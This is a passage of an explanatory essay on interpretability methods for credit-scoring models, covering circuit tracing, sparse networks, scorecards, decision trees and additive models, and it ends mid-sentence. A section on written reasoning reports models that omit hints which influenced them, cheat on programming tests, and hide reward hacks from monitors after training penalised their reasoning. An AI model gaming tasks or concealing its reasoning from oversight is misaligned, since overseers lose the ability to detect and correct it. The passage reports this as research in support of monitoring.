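The penalty that keeps the description short can also make it wrong. In the two-neuron network, the activity (0.7, 0.7) could come from heavy borrowing at strength 1, or from late payments and unstable income at strength 0.7 each. The penalty is 1 for the first description and 1.4 for the second, so the autoencoder will output heavy borrowing, even for an applicant who has the other two problems and no large debts.

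The patterns also have to be named. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding the activity, whether or not the patterns are readable. A person or a language model names each pattern afterwards from the inputs that activate it most. The name is usually tested by how well it predicts when the pattern will be active, but this test can't distinguish the right name from one for something correlated with it. A pattern labelled "unstable income" might actually respond to self-employment, and nobody would notice until the lender had enough self-employed applicants with steady earnings.

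### Following an answer through the network

Researchers can know which internal features are active without knowing how those features led to the output. To trace how, they use circuit tracing. They replace the network's layers of neurons with transcoders, which are components trained to reproduce those layers' output from a small number of internal features. They then draw an attribution graph for one input, where lines show how strongly each feature influenced later features and the network's final output.

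The best-known example comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who in 2025 asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a feature for "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". As Šekrst and Geld recount, the researchers then suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is a real test because the predicted change would probably not have happened if the account of the intermediate step were wrong.

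The test was run on the original model, but the graph describes the replacement. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that researchers make the two match on a given input by adding an error term for whatever each transcoder misses. If a layer's true output is 10 and the transcoder produces 8, the error term supplies the other 2. Because this guarantees an exact match, the match is not evidence that the explanation is complete. The error terms are not negligible either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing some of the error terms in similar circuits built from sparse autoencoders severely disrupted the model.

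*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two measures of how much a graph leaves unexplained. The completeness score is the share of influence on each feature that comes from readable parts of the graph, averaged over the features according to their importance. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of influence from the input to the answer that passes only through readable parts. If errors supply a fifth of the influence at each of three successive steps, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is about 0.8³, or 0.51.

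The graphs have another gap because researchers usually hold the model's attention fixed. Attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, so a graph can show what the model took from the word "Dallas" without explaining why it drew on that word. The graphs can also be very large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps up to 7,500 internal features per graph before pruning for display. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph took a lot of skilled work. A lender that refuses thousands of people a month could hardly do that work for each refusal.

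### A complete account of a very small task

Researchers can get further if they train the network to be easy to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had only a few connections. The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task.

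One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For instance, after a line that begins print('hello, the model should produce a single mark. The team traced the whole process:

1. An early layer produces two signals. The "quote detector" is positive for an opening mark of either kind. The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
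2. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the detector to locate the opening mark.
3. The head copies the classifier's value from there to the end of the text. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative value produces a single one.

This circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and nine connections, and it does the task almost perfectly. To check that it was sufficient, Gao and colleagues froze every other node at its average value, and the model still closed the quotes correctly. To check that it was necessary, they froze only the circuit's nodes, and performance collapsed. They also changed individual nodes' activity by hand to test their descriptions of those nodes.

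So the account covers nearly all of the model's behaviour on this task, but the task is tiny. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and only nine matter for this task. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The team chose tasks that looked simple and interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a working day on each.

Gao and colleagues understood a second circuit well enough to predict the model's mistakes. The task was to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. They found that the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If each bracket counts as 1, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2. Two among 40 average 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket produces among 10. The model should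 therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did get such lists wrong. Adding extra brackets in a comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets. Long lists caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability too, although the team had not traced those networks.

This is the kind of explanation a supervisor would want, because it identifies cases where the model will fail before they come up. At a given level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run. The team had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and it considers the method unlikely ever to produce a leading language model. A bank might not mind a thousandfold increase in computation for a credit model that trains in minutes. But credit decisions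 may depend on dozens of weak signals, so they might not break down into circuits as neat as the one for quotation marks.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model to match an ordinary model that was already trained, along with "bridges" that translate activity from one to the other. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and the team calls this work preliminary.

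### Networks with named parts

A concept bottleneck network passes all its information through a layer of concepts that people named in advance. A lender's version might estimate from bank transactions whether the applicant's income is stable and whether her debts are growing, then combine only those estimates in a short formula. A loan officer who knows one estimate is wrong can correct it and see whether the decision changes.

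Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who popularised the design in 2020, found that it matched an ordinary network at grading arthritis from knee X-rays and was somewhat less accurate at identifying birds. Labelling is usually a bigger drawback than lost accuracy, because someone has to mark each training case for each concept. The concept names can also be misleading. If the network outputs 0.73 for "stable income" where 0.71 would be right, the extra 0.02 may reflect something else, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, and the formula will use it.

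XNNTab, a network for data in tables, avoids the labelling by finding its concepts during training. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, train an ordinary network, attach a sparse autoencoder to its last hidden layer, and make the final output a weighted sum of the internal features:

output = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

A program then looks for a short rule that describes the training cases in which each feature is most active. The table compares XNNTab with an ordinary network on seven public datasets. The scores are macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1.

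| Dataset | Ordinary network | XNNTab | Active internal features per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.693 | 0.700 | 19 |
| Income | 0.796 | 0.795 | 29 |
| Bank customers who leave | 0.751 | 0.752 | 33 |
| Spam | 0.945 | 0.948 | 3 |
| Forest cover | 0.870 | 0.878 | 115 |
| Gestures | 0.632 | 0.634 | 32 |
| Car ratings | 0.955 | 0.955 | 27 |

The readable version lost almost no accuracy. But on the credit data, logistic regression, a simple formula that weights each input, scored 0.701, so a lender with that dataset would have had no reason to use a network.

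Elhadri and colleagues overstate how readable XNNTab is when they call it "fully interpretable". On the credit data, explaining one decision takes 19 rules with about three conditions each, or some 55 in all. The rules are also incomplete. In the income data, one feature has the rule "not married, aged 37 or under, and below a certain level of education". Everyone in the training data who fits this rule activates the feature strongly, but they make up only 61% of the people who do. The rule does not cover the other 39%, although the network uses the feature for them too. For some features the program finds no rule, yet they still count towards the output. The output is an exact sum of the features' contributions, but the rules used to describe those features are another post-hoc approximation, as Elhadri and colleagues partly concede in their conclusion.

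Many of the rules also overlap. Two others in the income data are almost the same as that one, with age limits of 34 and 31. A 30-year-old could activate all three, and a lender that listed the four strongest features in a refusal letter might give her the same reason three times. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), acknowledged that several rules were redundant and proposed pruning them. Even with the redundancy, an auditor can see at once from the income rules that the model relies heavily on marital status and age, which a lender would have to know before using anything similar for credit.

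### Turning activity into sentences

In 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a language model's internal activity in English. One copy of the model turns the activity of a single layer into a few short phrases, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the phrases alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. According to Šekrst and Geld, the rebuilt activity captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original for three Claude models.

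They object that this tests whether the phrases contain enough information to identify the activity, not whether they describe it truthfully. If a lender's files from its Salzburg branch all look alike, the phrase "a Salzburg file" might be enough to rebuild the activity, even if the branch had no effect on the decision. The objection is sound, but Anthropic did not rely on rebuilding alone. In one case, the phrases described a plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit". When researchers changed the word to "mouse" and fed the resulting difference in activity back into the model, it ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

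Researchers have also used the method to find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language, and the phrases suggested that the model was treating these users as Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer. They could confirm the fault by looking at the data, so it didn't matter much whether the phrases faithfully described the model's internal state.

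### Does a model's written reasoning mention what influenced it?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An institution that used one to assess applications would have a ready-made, plain-language explanation for every decision at almost no cost.

Researchers can test such an explanation by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic added hints about the answers to questions it gave models. If a model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the hint very probably caused the change. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only one time in four on average. Newer models may do better. A lender could run the same test on the model it uses by adding an irrelevant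 detail to a set of files, finding the decisions that change, and checking whether the stated reasons mention the detail.

A model's written reasoning can help people detect misconduct even when it omits a great deal. Naru News also describes a 2025 OpenAI study of a model that cheated on programming work by ending tests early. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%.

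That advantage can disappear if developers train a model to write more acceptable reasoning. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of earning a high mark without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

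- The words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- The signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of which the model did not mention, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which it did not mention. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The result comes from one small run that Google did not use for any released model, but in the OpenAI work, too, the model kept cheating after it stopped writing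 about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A lender could make this mistake with good intentions. If it corrected a model each time the reasoning mentioned an applicant's age, the model might learn to leave age out of the text while still using it to make decisions. Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning when instructed to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not exist yet.

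One response is to check the text against the network's internal activity. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected parts of a model's reasoning to find where the text and the internal activity diverge. The check depends on the same replacement models as other circuit tracing, so it inherits their unexplained errors.

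### Who could use these accounts?

The methods differ in whether they could support a letter to one applicant, a description of the system's general logic, or a supervisor's work.

| Approach | Reasons for one person's outcome | General logic | Evidence for a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | Possible, but slow and incomplete | Poor, since each graph covers one input | Good for investigating a suspicious output |
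| Network with few connections | Nearly complete for very simple tasks | One task at a time | Strong where a circuit predicts failures |
| Concept bottleneck | Good, if the concepts carry only what their names suggest | Good | Strong, since staff can correct a concept and rerun the model |
| XNNTab | Exact sum, approximate wording | Complete in form, but long | Good for finding reliance on sensitive inputs |
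| Natural language autoencoder | Weak | Weak | Useful for leads that someone can check |
| Written reasoning | Easy to read, but may omit the real reason | Weak | Useful when it mentions a problem |

The letter to an applicant is the most demanding use, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons in every case. In a circuit graph, the principal reason may lie in the part covered by the error terms. With written reasoning, the lender can check a stated reason by rerunning the file with that detail changed. Checking for an omitted reason is much harder, because someone first has to guess what it might be.

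For explaining a model's general logic, a concept bottleneck with a handful of concepts comes closest to the concise, intelligible account that the Court of Justice requires. XNNTab's full list of rules would suit a technical auditor better than a customer.

Supervisors can use weaker evidence, because even a doubtful clue justifies a test that can settle the question. Finding no clue settles much less, so a bank that searches ten thousand pieces of written reasoning and finds no mention of age still has to change the ages in some of those files and see whether the decisions change.

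## How is a model made simple enough to follow?

A lender that keeps its model simple from the start doesn't have to work out the model's rules later. Selbst and Barocas list the main ways to do this: using fewer features, choosing a method whose output people can read, capping the model's size, penalising complexity during training, and allowing each feature to move the score in only one direction. A lender can combine these, and each makes a different part of the explanation easier.

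### Fewer features

Cutting features shortens the list of things that could have caused a refusal, and the list of data an applicant has to check for errors. It also makes an opaque model easier to test. If a network has five features and each can take ten values, there are 100,000 possible combinations, and the lender can score them all and look up the result for any applicant. With 20 such features there are 10²⁰, too many to score. The smaller network's weights are still no easier to read.

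A lender can choose the features by hand or let the training procedure choose them. Regularisation adds a charge for complexity to the quantity that training minimises. A common version for linear models, the lasso, minimises

error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|)

where each w is the weight on one feature and λ sets the price of weight. A feature that reduces the error too little to pay for its weight gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. Selbst and Barocas point out that this can make a model more accurate as well as shorter, because weak patterns in the training data are often accidents.

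Testing features one at a time is riskier. Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers. Each receives wages either weekly or monthly and owes repayments either weekly or monthly, and the four combinations are equally common. Everyone whose two schedules matched repaid, and everyone else defaulted. Half of the borrowers with weekly wages defaulted, and so did half of those with monthly wages, so the wage schedule looks useless. The repayment schedule looks useless for the same reason. A lender that tests the features separately will discard both, although together they predict every default.

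Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, built a method that scores features in pairs to avoid this mistake. Scoring them one at a time instead lowered the method's average AUC from 0.902 to 0.853, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The loss may be smaller on ordinary credit data, because 16 of the 40 test datasets were artificial and several of those contained such pairs by design.

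A lender can also shorten the list by combining many features into one, as Pratama and Tseng's lender did with the loan grade that hid a past default. This doesn't make the decision any easier to understand.

### Growing a decision tree

The usual way to build a decision tree is greedy, meaning that the algorithm picks the best next question without considering what comes after it. It starts with all the training cases in one group and tries every available yes-or-no question. A good question separates defaulters from repayers, and a common measure of how mixed a group remains is its entropy:

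H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of the group that defaulted. Entropy is 1 when half defaulted and 0 when all or none did. The algorithm chooses the question that gives the lowest average entropy in the two resulting groups, weighted by their size. It then repeats the process within each group until it reaches a stopping rule, such as a minimum group size. Each final group is a leaf, and the tree predicts whatever outcome was more common there.

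The greedy algorithm can go wrong with the 100 borrowers. Suppose the lender also knows who has a landline. Of the 50 borrowers with one, 20 defaulted, and of the 50 without, 30 did. The landline question lowers the average entropy from 1 to 0.97, while either schedule question leaves it at 1, so the algorithm starts with the landline. If each schedule is still uninformative on its own within each half, no single further question helps. If the algorithm stops there, the tree has two leaves and misclassifies 40 borrowers. If it continues, it has to split on both schedules on each side of the landline question, which gives eight leaves, whereas a tree that ignored the landline would need only four.

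CART and C4.5, two widely used greedy algorithms for building decision trees, never go back to change an earlier split. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, note that such an algorithm may add many extra splits to compensate for one bad split near the top. These make the explanation longer for reasons that have more to do with the search procedure than with borrowers.

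### Charging for every leaf

Hu and colleagues instead search for the tree that minimises one quantity for the whole tree:

R = error + λ × number of leaves

Here the error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf lowers the score only if it cuts the error by more than one percentage point. The two-leaf landline tree scores 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42, the eight-leaf tree scores 0 + 0.08 = 0.08, and the four-leaf tree has the lowest and therefore best score, 0 + 0.04 = 0.04.

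The penalty for leaves applies to the finished tree, so a question doesn't have to reduce errors as soon as it is added. Asking about the wage schedule removes no errors at first, but it is worth including once the repayment schedule follows. A greedy algorithm with the same penalty would reject the wage question and never reach the repayment one. *Branches* (2024) notes that CART uses a penalty of this kind, but only when it prunes a tree it has already grown, and pruning can't produce a tree that starts with a different question. CART's penalty counts splits instead of leaves, which makes no difference for yes-or-no questions because such a tree always has one more leaf than it has splits.

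There are too many possible trees to check each one. With ten yes-or-no features, Hu and colleagues count about 9 × 10²⁰ trees of up to four levels. Their program avoids checking most of them with a technique called branch and bound. It keeps track of the lowest score so far. For each partial tree, it adds up the errors in the leaves it has decided not to split further and the penalty for the leaves that already exist. No larger tree that keeps those leaves can score below that sum, so if the sum is no lower than the lowest score so far, the program discards all those larger trees at once.

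The penalty λ also rules out questions that apply to too few people. A leaf is wrong about at most half its cases, so splitting it can reduce the tree's error rate by at most half the leaf's share of the data. That reduction must be at least λ, so every question in an optimal tree has to apply to at least a fraction 2λ of the cases. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 borrowers, each question must apply to at least 20 of them. This gives some protection against rules that fit a handful of unusual people.

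Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that greedy choices hurt a tree's performance mostly near the top and very little near the leaves. Their program therefore searches thoroughly at the top and greedily below, which makes it over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods with almost no loss of performance. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that current methods find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

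The tree is optimal only for the features it is given, the training data and one value of λ. These programs need yes-or-no features, so someone first has to turn income into questions such as "above €30,000?", and the list may leave out a better threshold. The right λ can't be calculated, because it expresses how many more errors the lender will accept to give readers a tree with one fewer leaf.

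### Rule lists and scorecards

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads in order until one applies. For instance, a lender might refuse anyone who defaulted in the past year, approve anyone else who uses less than 30% of their credit limit, and refuse the rest. An optimal list is much easier to find than an optimal tree. With ten features and at most two conditions per rule, there are 55 possible rules and about eight million lists of up to four rules. CORELS, the program that Hu and colleagues built on, finds an optimal list and proves it is optimal. But a rule far down a list is harder to use than it looks, because it applies only to people who match none of the earlier rules.

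With a scorecard, the reasons for a refusal come straight from the points. The following example has four features and a cutoff of 60.

| Feature | Maximum | Applicant's points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Income relative to the loan | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 |

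The applicant misses the cutoff by five points. To find the reasons, the lender ranks the features by points lost. She lost 20 points each for payment history and time in her job, and five for her use of credit. Income can't be a reason, because she has full marks for it. The lender can put the other three in its letter without a separate explanation method, and anyone with the table can check them.

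The same table shows what would change the result. She needs five more points, and she could get them from her payment history, her time in the job, or full marks for her use of credit. Her use of credit lost her the fewest points, but it is probably the quickest to fix, because she may be able to pay down a card within weeks, while improving her payment history or building up time in the job takes much longer. A letter that ranked the reasons by points lost would be correct but could lead her to work on a slower fix first. With a scorecard, the lender can easily give her both the reasons and the ways to reach 60.

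These reasons come from comparing her with an ideal customer. The lender could instead compare her with people who only just passed, which is one of the methods suggested in the commentary on Regulation B. If those people averaged 20, 20, 8 and 12 points, she would trail them by ten points on payment history and three on time in her job, and would be ahead on the other two features. The letter would no longer list her use of credit, although reducing it would still get her the loan.

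### One direction only

Ranking features by their distance from an ideal customer makes sense only if the ideal is clear. It wasn't clear in Taylor's table, where the points for time at an address were erratic.

A monotonicity constraint prevents this by forcing the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. Selbst and Barocas write that these constraints are widespread in credit scoring because they let lenders generate reasons automatically. If a letter lists "time in current job" as a reason, the applicant can infer that staying longer won't hurt her.

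Developers can also impose the constraint on models that nobody can read. A large collection of trees stays opaque, but the lender can promise that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, will never lower anyone's score. The constraint would also have prevented the odd result that Freiesleben and colleagues found, in which a tree refused someone a loan but would have approved a slightly larger one.

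The constraint guarantees only the direction of an effect, not its size, so another year in the job might add ten points or none. It can also make a model miss a real pattern. If people with no credit accounts and people with very many both default more often than those in between, a model whose score can only rise or only fall as the number of accounts grows will get the risk wrong for one of the two groups.

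### A curve for each feature

The score in an additive model is the sum of one curve per feature, each read at the applicant's value:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Rudin gives age as an example of why that is too strict. In predictions of reoffending, risk should fall with age and then level off, which a curve can show and a straight line can't. A scorecard is also an additive model, one whose curves are flat steps with whole-number heights. The lender can therefore derive reasons from an additive model as it does from a scorecard, by comparing each curve's height at the applicant's value with its most favourable height.

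The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the best-known modern version. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how it is trained one feature at a time. For income, for example, the program trains a small decision tree to predict the model's remaining errors from income alone, then adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the income curve. It does the same for each of the other features and repeats the whole cycle as many as ten thousand times. Because each step is small, the order of the features makes little difference. Every tree uses a single feature, so all the income trees add up to one curve that a person can look at.

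Separate curves can't capture the effect of a borrower's mismatched schedules, because neither schedule matters alone. EBMs also include some pair terms, f(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as a heatmap, a grid whose colours show each combination's contribution. The developer sets the number of pairs, as *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) explains, and the program picks the most useful ones after training the single-feature curves. For the schedules, one grid with four cells would be enough.

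A curve can be easy to read and still make no sense. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) warns that an expert may be unable to justify what an EBM has learned. A dip in the curve at incomes around €41,000 might reflect something about those borrowers, or it might come from a few unrepresentative cases. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, point out that measuring a curve's uncertainty normally requires heavy computation with resampled data, which makes it hard to know which features matter. They propose a modified training method that gives margins of error with far less computation. Without such margins, a lender could send a letter that describes its model accurately but presents a chance pattern in the training data as a rule.

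### When readable models become hard to read

A readable type of model, such as a decision tree, can still be too big to follow. Capping a tree's depth may not be enough, because a tree with d levels can have 2ᵈ leaves, or 1,024 for ten levels. Limiting the number of leaves directly is better. Babbar and colleagues cite a survey in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to interpret, and preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves.

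EBMs can be much larger than they look from their handful of charts. Krishnamoorthy counted the separate parts a reviewer would have to inspect to know each model completely, and averaged the counts over 24 real datasets.

| Model | What counts as a part | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | A cell in the tables behind the curves and heatmaps | 2,278 |
| XGBoost, a large collection of trees | A leaf | 1,674 |
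| RuleFit, a weighted sum of short rules and single features | A rule or feature | 133 |
| Krishnamoorthy's method, version with pair formulas | A pattern, feature or pair formula | 134 |

By this count, the EBM is harder to audit than XGBoost, which people usually consider opaque. The comparison is unfair to the EBM, and Krishnamoorthy partly concedes this by saying that the parts are not equivalent. A reader can take in 50 neighbouring cells at a glance because they form one curve, which 50 leaves from different trees do not. For a single applicant, an EBM with 20 features and ten pairs needs only 30 numbers. Still, none of the models in the table meets Rudin's standard of fitting on an index card or a piece of paper. RuleFit's rules typically have three or four conditions each, so its 133 parts may contain several hundred conditions.

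Krishnamoorthy's method keeps a model simple by limiting how many parts it can have. The developer sets a number K, and the model may keep at most K patterns, K original features and K pair formulas. An institution could set K according to how many parts its reviewers have time to check.

### Conditions that don't matter

People usually explain a decision tree's result by listing the answers along the applicant's path. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that these lists often contain conditions that did not affect the result.

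Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a recent default, a bankruptcy or an unverified identity. A decision tree has to check these in some order, so an applicant whose only problem is an unverified identity may follow the path "no recent default, no bankruptcy, identity not verified". The last condition is enough for a refusal, and her clean record is clearly not a reason to turn her down. Izza and colleagues prove that if any one of m problems leads to refusal, every accurate tree has a path with m conditions where one would be enough, whatever order the conditions are checked in.

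Optimal trees also contain unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues examined a published optimal sparse tree for classifying games of tic-tac-toe and found a path with five conditions, two of which were enough to guarantee the prediction. In the optimal trees they took from earlier papers, between 55% and 75% of paths had at least one unnecessary condition. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found less redundancy in optimised trees than in ordinary greedy ones, but still a significant amount.

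A program can fix this quickly. It removes one condition from the path and checks whether anyone who meets the remaining conditions could reach a different outcome. If nobody could, it leaves the condition out and tries the next one. Unlike a LIME explanation, the shortened list is still exactly true of the model. A lender that uses a tree should run this check before it writes to applicants.

The order of the questions can mislead people too. If a lender approves only applicants who have a job and no recent default, its tree can start with either question and make identical decisions. But McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) show in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* that a standard measure of feature importance ranks the two differently depending on which comes first. They solve this by rewriting the tree as a list of sufficient conditions with nothing unnecessary in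 them, so that trees that always make the same decisions produce the same list.

This duplication is common. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that perform almost as well as the best one. McTavish and colleagues examined this set for data on whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison, and found that it held about 12,800 trees on average but only about 2,100 different decision rules. Someone who counted how many of those trees relied on a person's age would count many of the same rules several times.

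### Written rules that a language model carries out

*It's 2025* (Baker, 2025) proposes a model that consists entirely of written instructions. One language model, the "overseer", is given a few correctly and incorrectly classified cases and writes rules for separating the classes. A cheaper model, the "underling", applies the rules to each case separately. The overseer then receives the results and revises its rules, and the process ends after three rounds without improvement. Because sets of rules vary a lot in quality, the final system takes a majority vote of three.

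Language models already know a good deal about famous datasets, so Baker disguised the datasets. For example, the Titanic passenger list became a set of medical treatments, with new names and rescaled numbers. The system beat several standard readable methods on five of six datasets, but on the credit dataset it did slightly worse than always giving the most common answer.

Baker's argument is that the text people read is the same text that the computer executes, so the explanation and the model can't drift apart. Whether this works depends on the text. One set of rules for the Titanic, translated back from its disguise, predicts death for three groups and survival for everyone else:

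- passengers with at least four siblings or spouses aboard
- males aged 3.33 or over who boarded at Southampton
- females who boarded at Queenstown and paid less than 7.7 for their ticket

This is an ordinary rule list. A person can apply it by hand, and a few lines of conventional code could apply it with the same result every time.

Other rules in Baker's appendix are vague. One set has the underling predict survival by "carefully balancing each factor's contribution", and another has it use "quadratic scoring with asymmetric uncertainty zones" but gives no formula. Two people who followed these instructions could easily reach different answers. The underling does reach an answer, so it must supply the missing weights itself, and those weights are inside an opaque network. An applicant who read the instructions would learn roughly which factors the system used, but not why it refused her.

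The executor can also depart from clear rules. Baker reports that weaker models sometimes misread the instructions. Stronger models did not, but their answers could still vary from one run to the next, and some of the rules were incomplete or impossible to apply. Lending carries a further risk because a bank would not disguise its data as Baker did. An executor that reads a real application might draw on associations that are not in the rules, such as what it has learned about a neighbourhood or an occupation.

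Baker found no significant increase over time in the variety of vocabulary in the rules, and took this as a sign that they would remain comprehensible. But vague instructions can use plain words. A better test is to have a person or a conventional program apply the rules to a sample of cases and count how often their decisions differ from the language model's. If they never differ, the rules are interpretable and the lender can replace the language model with the program. If they often differ, the rules only partly describe how the system decides, and the lender still has to explain an opaque model.

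## How much accuracy does a simpler model lose?

A lender that replaces its neural network with a scorecard or a small decision tree may lend to more people who default and turn away more who would have repaid. Researchers have disagreed for 25 years about how much accuracy simpler models usually lose. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, particularly for data with meaningful features such as income or past arrests.

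Part of the dispute is about what counts as a simple model. In a later reply to Breiman, Rudin points out that he meant linear models and the trees that CART grows greedily, whereas she also includes additive models and optimised trees that fit on a page. There was already some evidence against Breiman in 2001, when Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, commented on Breiman's paper that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

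Rudin thinks a simpler model usually loses little or no accuracy on problems that are both tabular and noisy. In tabular data, each case is a row of features in a table. Outcomes are noisy when cases with the same features can turn out differently. For example, one of two borrowers with identical files may lose their job and default, and no model could predict which one from the files.

### Why a simple model should exist

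The theoretical case against Breiman rests on the Rashomon set, the group of near-best models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it as

R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

where F is a class of models, such as all trees with up to five levels, L(f) is the share of training cases that model f gets wrong, f̂ is the best model in the class, and θ is the extra error that the developer will tolerate. If the best tree gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 21% wrong.

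Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. For example, suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a cutoff, and multiples of €1,000 count as simple cutoffs. If all cutoffs from €20,300 to €24,800 work about equally well, the lender can choose from four simple ones, €21,000, €22,000, €23,000 and €24,000. Any range at least €1,000 wide must contain a simple cutoff, but a narrower range, such as €20,300 to €20,600, may contain none.

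The general argument replaces cutoffs with models, and euros with a distance that measures how much two models differ. If every complex model is within distance r of a simple one, and the Rashomon set contains K non-overlapping balls of radius r, then the set contains at least K simple models.

This is correct, but a lender can't easily check whether its own problem meets the conditions. One condition is that small trees closely approximate the complex models. Rudin and colleagues support this partly with a theorem that any boosted collection of trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree may have an enormous number of leaves, so the theorem doesn't show that a tree with seven leaves would be a close approximation.

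The good models also have to differ enough from one another, and having many of them doesn't guarantee this. For example, there are more than 30,000 whole-cent cutoffs from €20,300 to €20,600, and none of them is simple even though they are all good.

Even when both conditions hold, the simple model may be the least accurate one in the set. With θ at 0.01, it could make one more mistake per hundred cases than the best model. A developer can raise θ to make the set larger and more likely to contain a simple model, but this also increases the possible loss of accuracy.

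### From noisy outcomes to simple models

Semenova and colleagues give a reason to expect large Rashomon sets in data about people. Noise makes a model's quality harder to measure. Suppose a model gets 5% of cases wrong, and chance then reverses a fifth of the outcomes. The model now appears wrong in 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23% of cases. The variance of its errors, p(1 − p) for an error rate p, rises from about 0.05 to 0.18. In a sample of 1,000 cases, the measured error rate would typically be off by 1.3 percentage points, up from 0.7.

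A model that does well on its training cases is then more likely to disappoint on new ones. For the models that are truly close to the best, the following bound holds with probability 1 − δ:

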